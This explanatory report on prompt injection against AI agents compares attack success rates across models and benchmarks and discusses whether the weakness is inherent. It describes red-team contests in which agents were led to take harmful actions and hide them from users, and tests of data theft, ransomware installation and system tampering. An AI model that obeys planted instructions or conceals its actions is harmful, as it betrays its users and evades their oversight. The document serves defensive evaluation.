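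Each restriction also removes something useful the agent could do. An assistant that can read email but not send it has to leave every reply to the user. Requiring the user's approval for each action keeps the ability but takes up the user's attention. Asking only about actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse would keep the requests rare enough for the user to read them.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

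A developer who tests a defence against a fixed list of attacks learns only whether those attacks fail. The list is often public, so the model may have trained on it, or the developer may have adjusted the defence until it passed. A real attacker can study the defence before choosing what to try. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to published defences usually succeeded far more often than the attacks in the original evaluations.

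Tests with one attempt per case also exaggerate safety, because attackers who keep trying succeed more often, as with jailbreaks. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded by the 25th. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some situations seem to have resisted every attempt. Developers can't calculate the rate for many attempts from the rate for one, so they need to measure both.

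Before releasing a new model, developers can run an automated search for attacks on it, train the model on the attacks they find, and then search again. PROMPTFUZZ's creators did one round of this on GPT-3.5. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) describes a commercial example. OpenAI's internal testing found a new class of attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, and the company released a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it.

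Companies also use outside attackers, who may think of attacks that a search would miss. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly over the models, 0.5% would mean about 100 successful attacks. The rates would presumably have been higher if the agent hadn't also had to hide the action.

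### Results for current models

The widest recent comparison is *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor. It adds injections to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and tests whether an attacker can steal data, install ransomware or tamper with a system. Its leaderboard includes Claude Fable 5.2, two Gemini 4 models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The table lists these results beside figures from the developers' own reports.

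| Model | Test | ASR | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 2.4% | "k=5" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | 4.3% | "k=5" |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 7.6% | "k=5" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% | "k=5" |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% | "k=5" |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 2.0% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 0% | 129 scenarios, attempts per scenario not stated |
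| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 2.8% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's coding test | 0.41% | 200 per scenario |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% | Not stated |

PromptArmor's "k=5" probably means five runs of each case. Every rate on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, which would fit 42 cases run five times. If so, attacks succeeded five times against Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 times against Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between those two models is larger than the published margins of error, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is not. If runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together, the true margins are wider than the published ones.

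Newer models resist prompt injection better, though the improvement does not extend to every available model. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls it "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and their FrontierBreach failure rates, 7.6% for Astra and 33.3% for Sol, are consistent with this. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Grok 4.5, however, failed in 91.4% of cases on FrontierBreach.

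Indirect injection remains harder to resist than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness for the same model against direct attacks. The failure rate was therefore 2.87% for indirect attacks and 0.01% for direct ones, a nearly 300-fold difference, although the two tests may differ in difficulty. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) found the same pattern for GPT-5.6.

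Claude Opus 5's results show that quoting any of these numbers alone can mislead. No attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved injection in browsers. Zero in 129 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and the same model failed 10.0% of the time on FrontierBreach's office tasks. Anthropic has a commercial reason to report low rates and PromptArmor to report high ones, but the tests also differ in their tasks, their attacks and what they count as success.

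One company's results can be summarised in opposite ways. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the model broadly comparable to its predecessors and noted the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards blocked injections less effectively than before, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly in the card "beneath a reassuring headline". Both summaries can be right if the model did better on one test and worse on others. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that drew on the same card, reports an improvement in coding, from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41%.

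The 0.41% figure could be the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked, which would mean coding agents are very well protected. It could also be the share of individual attempts that worked, in which case an attacker with 200 independent tries at one scenario would succeed about 56% of the time.

### Whether the problem can be solved

Many specialists think vulnerability to prompt injection is inherent in current language models. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, argued that these models have no real boundary between instructions and data. George Chalhoub of University College London made much the same case in Fortune, saying that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

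The falling success rates do not refute this view, because they come from training, which makes a model less likely to obey planted text but not unable to. But a weakness can be inherent and still rarely lead to a successful attack. Companies employ people even though people can also be deceived. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI now thinks of injection as something like social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates an employee.

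A company protects itself against that kind of fraud partly by limiting what one deceived employee can do, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments. Those who think design can make the risk of prompt injection acceptable want to limit agents in the same way. Deep and colleagues argue that security boundaries belong in application code, and CaMeL puts them there. Eriksen, another specialist quoted in Fortune, faults AI browsers for lacking "strong isolation or a clear permission model", a criticism more of the products than of the models inside them.

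The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because one concerns the model and the other the system around it. A developer can accept that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions and still build a safe tool for sorting comments, where the worst outcome is a wrong label. But the comparison with employees fails at scale, because a fraudster has to deceive clerks one at a time, while a single web page can attack every agent that reads it. At a success rate of 2%, a page that 10,000 agents read would take control of about 200 of them.

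How much harm those 200 could do depends on their permissions, which is where the disagreement matters in practice. Companies want to sell agents that read everything, remember it and act without asking. The more an agent works this way, the less a careful design can restrict it, and the more its safety depends on the model's own resistance to prompt injection.
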